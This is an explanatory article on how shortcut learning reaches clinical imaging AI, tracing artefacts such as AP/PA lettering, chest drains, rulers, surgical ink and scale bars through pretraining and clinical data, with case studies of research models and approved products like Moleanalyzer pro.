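# How shortcuts from general pretraining reach clinical imaging AI

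## What is a shortcut, and how does a pretrained network become a clinical tool?

Medical imaging AI is software that examines X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs and similar pictures for signs of disease. Most of it runs on neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A network is trained by adjusting its weights using examples. Developers usually start with a network that can already sort other images, often ordinary photographs of animals and household objects, and train it further on clinical ones. The initial training is called pretraining, and the further training is called adaptation or fine-tuning.

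Adapting a pretrained network takes less data and time than training one from scratch, but some finished models rely on pen marks, tubes or lettering instead of signs of disease. This problem can come from the pretrained network or from the clinical data, and each source needs a different fix.

### Shortcuts, artefacts and confounders

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position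 and ignored shape. Shape, position and even a count of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answer on the training images, so those images could not show which rule the researchers wanted.

In medicine, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the recorded diagnosis in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and fails when conditions change. Artefacts and confounders are related but distinct. An artefact is something in an image that comes from equipment, handling or treatment, such as a ruler beside a mole. A confounder is a factor that correlates with the diagnosis in a particular dataset, so a model can use it in place of the disease. A chest drain is an artefact in any X-ray. It becomes a confounder in a dataset where patients with drains are more often ill, and a shortcut once a model relies on it. Some confounders, such as a patient's age, are not artefacts.

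Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, sort the confounders of medical images into a scheme they call MICCAT, the Medical Imaging Contextualized Confounder Taxonomy. It separates what belongs to the patient from what belongs to the surroundings, and divides each side in two:

- **Demographic attributes** (patient): age, sex, ethnicity. If the ill patients in a dataset are mostly old, a model can score signs of age.
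- **Anatomical confounders** (patient): properties of the body, such as breast density in a mammogram or hair on photographed skin.
- **External confounders** (environment): objects and overlays. Some are physical, like tubes and rulers, and some virtual, like an identification tag in the corner of an X-ray.
- **Imaging confounders** (environment): traces of how a machine made the picture, including noise, motion blur and scanner brand. If the hospital with the sickest patients also has the grainiest scanner, grain predicts illness.

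Distinguishing demographic from anatomical confounders matters because demographic confounders are often proxies for anatomical ones. Ethnicity recorded in a skin dataset, for example, may be a proxy for skin colour, which is visible in the images. A developer who knows which visible feature the model uses can correct for that feature directly.

### From photographs to a chest X-ray reader

The usual starting point is ImageNet, a collection of photographs gathered from the web and checked by hand. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues counted 14,197,122 images in the full collection (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Most pretraining uses a subset built for an annual competition, with 1,000 categories and more than a million training images. The categories include "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard" (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*,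 2016).

During pretraining, the network receives a photograph and produces a probability for each category. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the correct category gets a slightly higher probability next time. After many repetitions, the early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later layers respond to more complicated patterns. The final layer converts those patterns into category probabilities. The layers before it form the backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features.

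To build CheXNet, a research model, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) at Stanford University took a 121-layer network with ImageNet weights and replaced its final layer with one that had a single output, the probability of pneumonia. They then trained the whole network on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted the diagnoses for these images from radiology reports. The team shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and normalised its pixel values with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's photographs.

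Training consisted of lowering this quantity, the loss, over all the images:

L(X, y) = −w₊ · y · log p(Y = 1 | X) − w₋ · (1 − y) · log p(Y = 0 | X)

Here X is the image, y is 1 if the record lists pneumonia and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability that the network assigns to pneumonia. The constants w₊ and w₋ keep the many negative cases from outweighing the few positive ones. The formula has no term for where in the image the evidence lies, so any feature that helps predict y lowers the loss, whether a cloudy patch of lung or a letter in the corner of the image.

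Such a model can be written as p = σ(w · φ(X) + b), where φ is the backbone, w and b are the weights of the final layer, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. CheXNet used full fine-tuning, in which φ, w and b can all change. In frozen-feature transfer, only w and b change, so the clinical model can only reweight features that φ learned in pretraining. Developers also combine the two approaches. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on one collection of chest X-rays, then adapted them to a private collection with only the last layers unfrozen.

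Small datasets are the main reason to start from a pretrained network. Hospitals take enormous numbers of images, but, as Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026) point out in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, reliable annotations need experts, are expensive and run into privacy rules. One of their test tasks, sorting chest CT images into three cancer types and normal, had 944 usable images. A compact network that started from random weights was 25% accurate, no better than guessing among four classes. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1, was 0.125, compared with 0.855 when it started from weights pretrained on radiology images.

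Pretraining does not always help this much. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, cites work by Raghu and colleagues in which ImageNet pretraining often gave little improvement over lightweight models trained directly on the clinical images.

There are now several alternatives to ImageNet. One is RadImageNet (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which holds 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, but no X-rays, from 131,872 patients, sorted under 165 labels. Mei and colleagues reported higher AUCs (a measure of accuracy explained below) with RadImageNet than with ImageNet on all eight of their clinical tasks, with the largest gains on small datasets. Four years later, however, Kršul and colleagues got their best results with ImageNet in most of their combinations of network and task.

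Other models learn without category labels. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a comparison of chest X-ray models, includes CLIP, which learned by matching images to text; BiomedCLIP, which learned the same way from biomedical images and text; and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, a method known as self-supervision. Some self-supervised models, such as EVA-X-S, learned from chest X-rays. Large pretrained models like these are called foundation models because developers mean to adapt each one to many tasks. *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (Seelaboyina, 2026) reports an average AUC on ChestX-ray14 of about 0.828 for EVA-X-S, against 0.805 for the best single ImageNet network. EVA-X-S dropped to 0.798 with the training recipe meant for the ImageNet networks, so the recipe mattered about as much as the source of the weights.

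A commercial product needs more than a trained network. Chest-CAD, made by Imagen Technologies, marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays in eight categories. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) describes its development. Seventeen radiologists annotated 341,355 cases. The team trained a model built around ResNet-34, a widely used backbone, and chose a cut-off score for each category on cases set aside for tuning. With the cut-offs fixed, they tested the system on 20,000 further cases, then had 24 physicians read X-rays with and without its help. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared Chest-CAD for sale in July 2021 (FDA, 2021).

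Anderson and colleagues do not state in the main text which weights the backbone started from. Other clinical tools have a documented link to ImageNet. *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence algorithm for classifying tuberculosis* (2025) describes three chest X-ray models whose backbones all use ImageNet weights.

### What an AUC rewards

Most of these results are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUC is the probability that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to score healthy patients higher than diseased ones. The 14-disease version of CheXNet had an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.925 for an enlarged heart.

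The number depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can earn a good one without looking at the lungs. Many chest X-rays carry the letters "AP" or "PA" near a corner, for the direction in which the beam crossed the body. Staff often take AP images with a portable machine, at the bedside of patients too ill to stand. Suppose that in one hospital the letters AP appear on 80% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without, and that a model scores an image high when it finds the letters and low otherwise. If a is the share of diseased images with the letters and b the share of healthy ones, and ties count as half, then

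AUC = ½ + (a − b) / 2

which comes to 0.80 here. That is higher than CheXNet's figure for pneumonia. CheXNet need not have used any such cue, but an AUC of that size cannot rule one out.

In a test set from the same hospital, the letters again appear on 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones, so the letter-reading model scores 0.80 again and appears to pass. Rajpurkar and colleagues made sure that no patient appeared in both their training and test sets. This prevents a network from scoring well by recognising individual patients, but not by using hospital practices that affect every patient's images. At a hospital that prints AP on every image, the model's AUC falls to 0.5. In a reversed-correlation test, where the letters appear on 20% of the diseased images and 80% of the healthy ones, it falls to 0.20.

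Text of this kind reaches commercial training sets. Lunit INSIGHT, a chest X-ray product certified for sale in Europe, learned from images with the AP and PA annotations left in, according to *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (2026) reports that its developers used 146,717 radiographs from a single hospital in Seoul. The product could therefore have learned to rely on the letters, but neither fact shows that it does.

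Testing on images from elsewhere helps detect shortcuts, but developers long neglected it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which only 6% of 516 imaging studies had done such testing. Chest-CAD's 20,000 test cases came from 12 of the 15 centres that had supplied its training data. Its makers also tested it on 922 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, where Anderson and colleagues found an AUC of 0.975, almost identical to the 0.976 on their own cases. This is good evidence against shortcuts peculiar to the original centres, but weaker evidence against shortcuts that most hospitals share, which probably include the link between AP images and very sick patients.

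### Three routes into a finished model

The same letters can influence a clinical model in three ways, which differ in what the pretraining and the clinical data each contribute.

**Inherited reliance** can arise even when the shortcut is absent from the clinical training data. Suppose the developer crops the corners off every training X-ray, removing all letters. The backbone may still contain a feature that responds to letters, because they were useful for classifying photographs. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest they would be useful for ImageNet's computer keyboard category, for example. If that feature also responds faintly to something in the cropped X-rays, the final layer may give it some weight. Clinical training doesn't penalise the response to letters, because none of the cropped images contain any. When the hospital later uses uncropped images, the letters shift the score. *When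 does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated an effect of this kind outside medicine, using a yellow circle that ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls.

**Inherited sensitivity** requires both a false clue in the clinical data and a pretrained feature that makes the clue easy to use. Suppose the corners now stay in, and the letters appear on 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones. The backbone already has a letter feature, so training can exploit the correlation by raising a few weights in the final layer. A feature for hazy lung tissue may take much longer to form, because classifying photographs of leopards and vases didn't require one. With the same X-rays, a backbone without the letter feature would produce a model that relies less on the letters. Juodelyte and colleagues found a gap of this kind between ImageNet and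 RadImageNet backbones.

A **locally learned shortcut** comes from the clinical data, regardless of the backbone. Suppose a network starts from random weights and trains on data with the same 80% and 20% figures. The letters are sharp, bright and always in roughly the same place, while pneumonia is faint and varies from patient to patient. Training can still produce a letter detector, because detecting letters is the easiest way to lower the loss. The network that sorted stars from moons by position also learned its shortcut without photographs.

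Two changes to an experiment separate these routes. The first is to remove the correlation from the clinical data. If the finished model still reacts to the letters more than one trained from scratch does, the excess is inherited reliance. The second is to keep the correlation and swap the backbone. Reliance that appears with every backbone, including one with random weights, points to local learning, while differences between backbones point to what pretraining contributed. Each route also needs its own repair. Covering the letters in the clinical training images removes the false clue but can leave inherited reliance untouched. A new backbone may remove what came from the photographs, but the model can still learn to use the letters from the hospital's own X-rays.

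## Which medical imaging models have been shown to rely on artefacts?

Researchers have found models that rely on artefacts in X-rays of the chest, hip and knee, in skin images and in breast MRI. Most of the models started from ImageNet weights, but few of the studies tested whether the starting weights made a difference.

### Pneumonia models that recognise the hospital

The most detailed early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), applied CheXNet's method to X-rays from other hospitals. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, many of them too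 unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its criteria for a positive label were also broader, and included X-rays for which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because, in a mixed test set, recognising the hospital is enough to rank most pneumonia images above most of the others. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. By the formula in the previous section, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image should have an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, which ignores the lungs, and got 0.861.

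They then trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right made this easy, but other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model built for one hospital can therefore also rely on where an X-ray was taken to predict pneumonia.

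To test whether the pneumonia models used this shortcut, the team built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the hospitals used for training and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana estimates are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network was using the hospital as a stand-in for the disease.

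### COVID-19 models and shortcuts that travel

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors by taking positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and negatives from ChestX-ray14. A model trained on it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A model trained on the Spanish images instead, where both classes came from the same region, also did well on familiar sources and poorly on new ones.

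The team looked for the cause in several ways. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a prediction, picked out the lungs in some images, but also left/right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. A separate network, trained to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, changed both the lungs and the markers. The most direct test was to edit the images by hand. In one pair of images, swapping the markers multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These edits are better evidence of the markers' influence than a saliency map because everything else in the image stayed the same.

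External testing would have missed some of these shortcuts. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative patients in both datasets, so a model that used it would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether an X-ray was AP or PA, at hospitals that were not in their training data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and warned that good external results do not rule out shortcuts.

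Cropping the images does not necessarily help either. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, cropped each X-ray to the lung area to remove dates, letters and arrows. They trained a model to separate German COVID-19 cases from American cases of other pneumonia. It had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from the same sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere, where some of the cues were probably associated with the opposite class. When both classes came from Valencia, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63, a smaller but still large drop.

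### Traces of treatment and triage

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is far easier to see on an X-ray than the air. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined Zech's published reproduction of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. Of the patients with a pneumothorax, 80% had a drain. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with drains and only 0.77 for those without, who are the untreated patients in danger.

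Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite a later study that found the same pattern in a second dataset, CheXpert. A gap between two groups of patients is weaker evidence than an edited image, because the cases with drains were also more numerous and had more reliable labels, and either difference could also have raised the AUC. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports on a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a foundation model for medical images. On a balanced test set, the classifier was overconfident about pneumothorax in patients with drains and underconfident in those without, as would be expected if it treated the drain itself as a sign of disease.

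Hospital routine can leave less visible traces in images. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a fracture detector trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 572 showed a fracture. The detector had an AUC of 0.78. The same image features could also be used to predict the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

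To measure how much patient and hospital variables contributed to the model's performance, the team paired each fracture image in the test set with a fracture-free image from a similar patient. Matching by age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Also matching by body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When the scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables were matched too, the AUC was 0.52, which is no better than chance.

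The model's design may have made this outcome likely. Badgeley and colleagues kept the ImageNet backbone frozen and compressed its 2,048 features into ten numbers that captured the main differences between images. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so the final classifier may have received little information about fractures. Another hip fracture model, by Gale and colleagues in Australia, kept an AUC of 0.99 on matched patients, although they were matched on fewer variables. It had about twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures, and close-ups of the hip joint at much higher resolution.

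### Rulers and coloured patches in skin images

Kelly and colleagues cite a model that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often in photographs of cancer.

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) tried to reproduce the effect of rulers in skin lesion images on a model's predictions. Winkler and colleagues had already measured this effect in a proprietary network, after finding a similar one for surgical ink. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei removed benign images with rulers from a public training set and duplicated malignant images with rulers, choosing the number of copies to control the strength of the bias. They then pasted rulers onto test images of 130 lesions to compare predictions for the same lesion with and without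 a ruler. Because they strengthened the correlation between rulers and malignancy on purpose, the experiment is better suited to testing remedies than to measuring how often ordinary training data causes the problem.

In a widely used public collection of skin images, coloured patches are a cue for a benign diagnosis. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found them in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Their network had an AUC of 0.93 on the full test set and 0.87 when they left out the images with patches. A network trained without any patched images had nearly the same scores, 0.93 and 0.88, so most of the drop must be due to something other than reliance on the patches. Perhaps the lesions photographed with patches were easier to recognise as benign.

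Heatmaps showed the first network responding to the patches. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that Nauta and colleagues later tested this directly by inserting patches into malignant images, and that their classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of them once the patches were added.

Skin lesion images contain cues other than rulers and patches. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) examines five: dark corners, hair, ink, and the borders and bubbles of the gel that doctors put on the skin. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues trained a model on images with all information about the lesion removed. It was still more accurate than a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance.

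### Knees, beans and breast MRI

In 2024 a team at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, habits with no plausible connection to the image. ZME Science reports accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. Those numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each, since always guessing the more common answer might do as well. The researchers did not attribute the results to chance. They wrote that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", as quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

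Dartmouth Health points to differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers as cues the networks could use. If diet varies by location, a network could predict it better than chance by recognising the site. Removing these cues had only limited success because the networks found other patterns. A network could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

In a more controlled study, *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish breast MRI slices with a tumour from those without, using scans from more than 900 patients with cancer. They built training sets in which a property unrelated to the tumour matched the label perfectly, then tested the networks on patients for whom it did not. In one set, every tumour slice came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla scanner. People cannot tell the two kinds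 of image apart by eye. The networks were 99% accurate on validation images with the same false link, but only 52% and 55% accurate on the test set. When the tumour-free training images were turned upside down instead, accuracy was 100% in validation and 52% on the test set. With ordinary random splits, test accuracy was between 77% and about 82%.

Other properties lowered test accuracy much less. When all the tumour slices came from white patients and all the tumour-free ones from Asian patients, accuracy was still 71% to 72%. It was similar for menopausal status and slightly higher for type of surgery. Field strength and orientation probably had a larger effect because they are easier for a network to detect. The strength of the correlation cannot explain the difference, because the correlation was perfect in every set. The study does not show how often hospital datasets contain links this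 strong, and few are likely to be perfect.

Some shortcuts cannot be detected from accuracy scores. *Mask of Truth* compared networks on images with different regions covered and found strong evidence that chest X-ray models used irrelevant areas. For models of glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy scores showed no such evidence. Heatmaps could not show whether these models used shortcuts either, because a network can use the right part of the eye but the wrong feature within it.

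### Which studies compared starting points?

The table lists the backbone in each of the main cases and what, if anything, the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Task and suspected cue | How the researchers tested it | Backbone and starting weights | Comparison with another backbone or a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Pneumonia; hospital | External test; varied pneumonia rates by hospital | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | None |
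| DeGrave and colleagues | COVID-19; markers, positioning | External test; saliency maps; edited images | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | AlexNet from random weights; simple classifier on frozen ImageNet features |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | COVID-19; image source | External test after cropping to the lungs | ResNet-50, ImageNet, mostly frozen | VGG-16, also ImageNet, on familiar sources only |
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Pneumothorax; chest drains | Review of errors; separate AUCs with and without drains | DenseNet-121, following CheXNet (ImageNet) | None |
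| *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* | Pneumothorax; chest drains | Confidence with and without drains | MedImageInsight, medical images | Unclear |
| Badgeley and colleagues | Hip fracture; scanner, priority, patient traits | Matched patients | Inception-v3, ImageNet, frozen | Random weights for grouping images, not for detecting fractures |
| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | Melanoma; rulers | Rulers pasted onto test images | EfficientNet-B3, ImageNet | Four other pretrained architectures |
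| Rieger and colleagues | Skin cancer; coloured patches | Heatmaps; test set with and without patches | VGG16, ImageNet, early layers frozen | None |
| Won and colleagues | Breast tumour; field strength, orientation | False link in training, absent from the test | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, both ImageNet | The two with each other; no random start |
| Dartmouth Health | Diet from knee X-rays; site, equipment | Target unrelated to the knee | Convolutional networks, weights unclear | Unclear |

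A study without such a comparison can show that a model used an artefact, but not where the tendency came from. The drain result, for example, would look the same whether ImageNet features made tubes easy to detect or the network learned to find them from the X-rays alone. The breast MRI study compared two architectures, but both started from ImageNet, so that comparison does not solve the problem.

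DeGrave and colleagues came closest to properly testing whether pretraining contributes to this failure. Their AlexNet started from random weights, and its performance dropped at least as much at new hospitals as that of the pretrained DenseNet-121. Evidently, a model can fail in this way without pretraining on photographs. But AlexNet is also a simpler network, so the comparison changed both architecture and pretraining and does not isolate the effect of the ImageNet weights.

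Two studies, by Zech and colleagues and by Won and colleagues, varied the clinical data instead. In both, the models maintained their performance on new patients when the false correlation was absent, and did much worse when it was present. The clinical data was therefore necessary for those failures. Pretraining may still have made them worse through sensitivity the models inherited from it, but neither study included a network trained from scratch for comparison.

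## Have shortcuts been found in products already in clinical use?

Yes, shortcuts have been found, at least in skin cancer software. The clearest evidence concerns Moleanalyzer pro, a program from the German company FotoFinder Systems. It scores images of moles for signs of cancer and has European approval as a medical device. Surgical ink and some of the scale bars that appear in skin images raise its scores. Researchers have also found a smartphone app that reacts to the tint of a photograph. For newer products built on foundation models, companies have published accuracy figures but little that would reveal a shortcut.

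### Surgical ink

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested whether the ink affects the product's scores. They used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light, to photograph 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without the ink. They made a third set of images by cropping the photographs to remove the ink and focus on the lesion. Because each lesion was compared with itself, differences between patients can't explain any change in score.

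The network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as malignant. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that score above this cut-off, and specificity is the share of benign moles that do not.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles scored as malignant | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
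| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the melanoma scores, and the false-positive rate went from 15.9% to 54.2%. Sensitivity also rose because one more melanoma crossed the cut-off, but this is hardly better detection when over half of the harmless moles crossed it too. Heatmaps linked the false alarms to the ink.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it fell much less. Every lesion in the second set had ink, so the scores rose together and most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have seen a slightly weaker model and missed that it raised a false alarm for most benign moles.

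A test on routine images could also miss the problem. If one benign mole in ten had ink on it, specificity would fall only from 84.1% to about 80%, which could be mistaken for normal variation between clinics. If doctors mostly mark the moles that worry them, the shortcut could raise the AUC.

Cropping reduced the false alarms to 3, fewer than the 17 in the photographs that never had ink, so something besides ink must also affect the scores. It could be the surrounding skin or the size of the lesion in the frame, since cropping changes both.

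Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was common in the melanoma images used for training. If so, it learned the shortcut from these images rather than from general pretraining, although the pretrained backbone could have made the ink easier to use. Confirming this would require counting the inked images among the more than 120,000 used for training, or training a second network without the inked ones.

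The published descriptions do not establish whether the network started from ImageNet weights. *Man against machine reloaded* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues) describes the product as a modified version of Google's Inception-v4 architecture, trained specifically on dermatoscope images. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* (Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) names the same architecture and reports a training set of 100,021 benign and 29,466 malignant images. Neither paper gives the starting weights in its main text. The network probably did start from ImageNet weights, because Google developed Inception-v4 to classify ImageNet photographs and weights trained on them are easy to obtain. But the ink study had no comparison network that could show whether pretraining contributed to the shortcut.

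### Scale bars and later tests of the same product

Winkler, Sies and colleagues ran a similar experiment with scale bars, the ruler-like lines that show a lesion's size. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), they again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They digitally added bars from different manufacturers to make six altered versions of each image. The network, by then trained on more than 150,000 images, had a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953 on the images without bars.

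Four of the six bars lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network classified every benign mole as malignant. Two bars also significantly reduced the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than chance. A scale bar could therefore disrupt the network's ranking of the lesions as well as raise their scores. No bar left sensitivity above 95.7%, so at least one melanoma scored below the cut-off even when all 107 benign moles scored above it.

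The remaining two bars did not significantly reduce specificity, so the design of the bar matters. This could be because some manufacturers' bars appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training set, or because a pretrained feature responds to one style of line and not another. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Standard validation had shown little sign of such problems. In the study by Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, the product performed about as well as most of the 96 dermatologists who assessed the same 100 cases. Haenssle, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Skin lesions of face and scalp*, then tested it on four outside collections. On three of them, with 4,592 images in total, the AUC was between 0.926 and 0.945. These are good results on varied images, but they don't measure how much a mole's score changes when someone adds ink.

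The fourth collection held 240 face and scalp lesions from Queensland, Australia. Specificity there was 48.4%, and the AUC was 0.814. Haenssle and colleagues suggest this may be because many of the benign lesions lay beside badly sun-damaged skin. That would be consistent with the ink experiment, in which there were fewer false alarms when the images showed less of the surrounding skin. But the Australian collection also included many small, early melanomas, which are hard to tell from benign lesions, and the team did not edit the skin to see whether the scores changed. Unlike ink, sun damage raises a person's risk of skin cancer, so a network that responds to it is using real information about the patient, though not evidence that the particular lesion is malignant.

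In a 2026 test at Heidelberg University Hospital, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured how much the scores vary when nothing important changes (*Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*). They took 2,744 images of 385 lesions, rotating the camera, changing the zoom or repeating the shot. The score changed by 0.10 on average, and the classification changed in 7.5% of repeat images. Ordinary variation is therefore too small to explain the effect of ink, which had moved at least 41 of the 107 benign moles (38%) across the cut-off.

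Zimmermann and colleagues did not vary ink or scale bars, so their favourable results do not show that newer versions of the product have overcome the problem. When Vollmer and colleagues tested the product on ordinary close-up photographs in 2025, they still cropped the images to reduce the influence of skin markings and of dark corners, a shadow around the edge of the picture. Large dark corners also lower the product's specificity.

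FotoFinder now offers a partial remedy. According to its product page, *Moleanalyzer pro*, the online version can display a heatmap to help doctors see which areas contributed most to a score and "whether artifacts may have influenced it". The doctor still has to notice the problem and decide what the score would have been without the artefact. A heatmap can highlight a patch of ink, but it is less useful for something that affects the whole picture, such as colour balance.

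Researchers at Heidelberg led all of these tests, and Haenssle, an author of the scale-bar study, helped develop the prototype. That connection is a reason to test the product's overall accuracy independently. But if anything, it makes the ink and scale-bar results more credible, because they are unfavourable to the product.

### Smartphone apps and colour balance

The ink and scale-bar experiments each tested a shortcut that researchers already suspected. Alex DeGrave, who also led the COVID-19 study described earlier, worked with Cai and other colleagues using a method that does not require a suspected shortcut. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five skin cancer classifiers. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. A third was a 2018 version of ModelDerm, a research model whose later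 version has European approval. The other two were reproductions of research models.

The models were hard to obtain. The team extracted the apps' networks from their Android installation files, and the developers of several other classifiers declined to share theirs. The team had to use the 2018 version of ModelDerm because its developers withheld the latest one, citing plans to commercialise it.

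For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network to alter skin images enough to move the classifier's prediction across the cut-off, while keeping them realistic and close to the originals. This gave them two versions of each lesion, one that the classifier scored as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists then compared the versions without knowing which was which and recorded every difference they saw. If hair kept appearing in the benign versions, for example, the classifier probably treated hair as a sign that a lesion was harmless.

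Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists use it too. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and pinkness. Scanoma scored one benign lesion as malignant partly because the skin beside it lacked prominent grooves.

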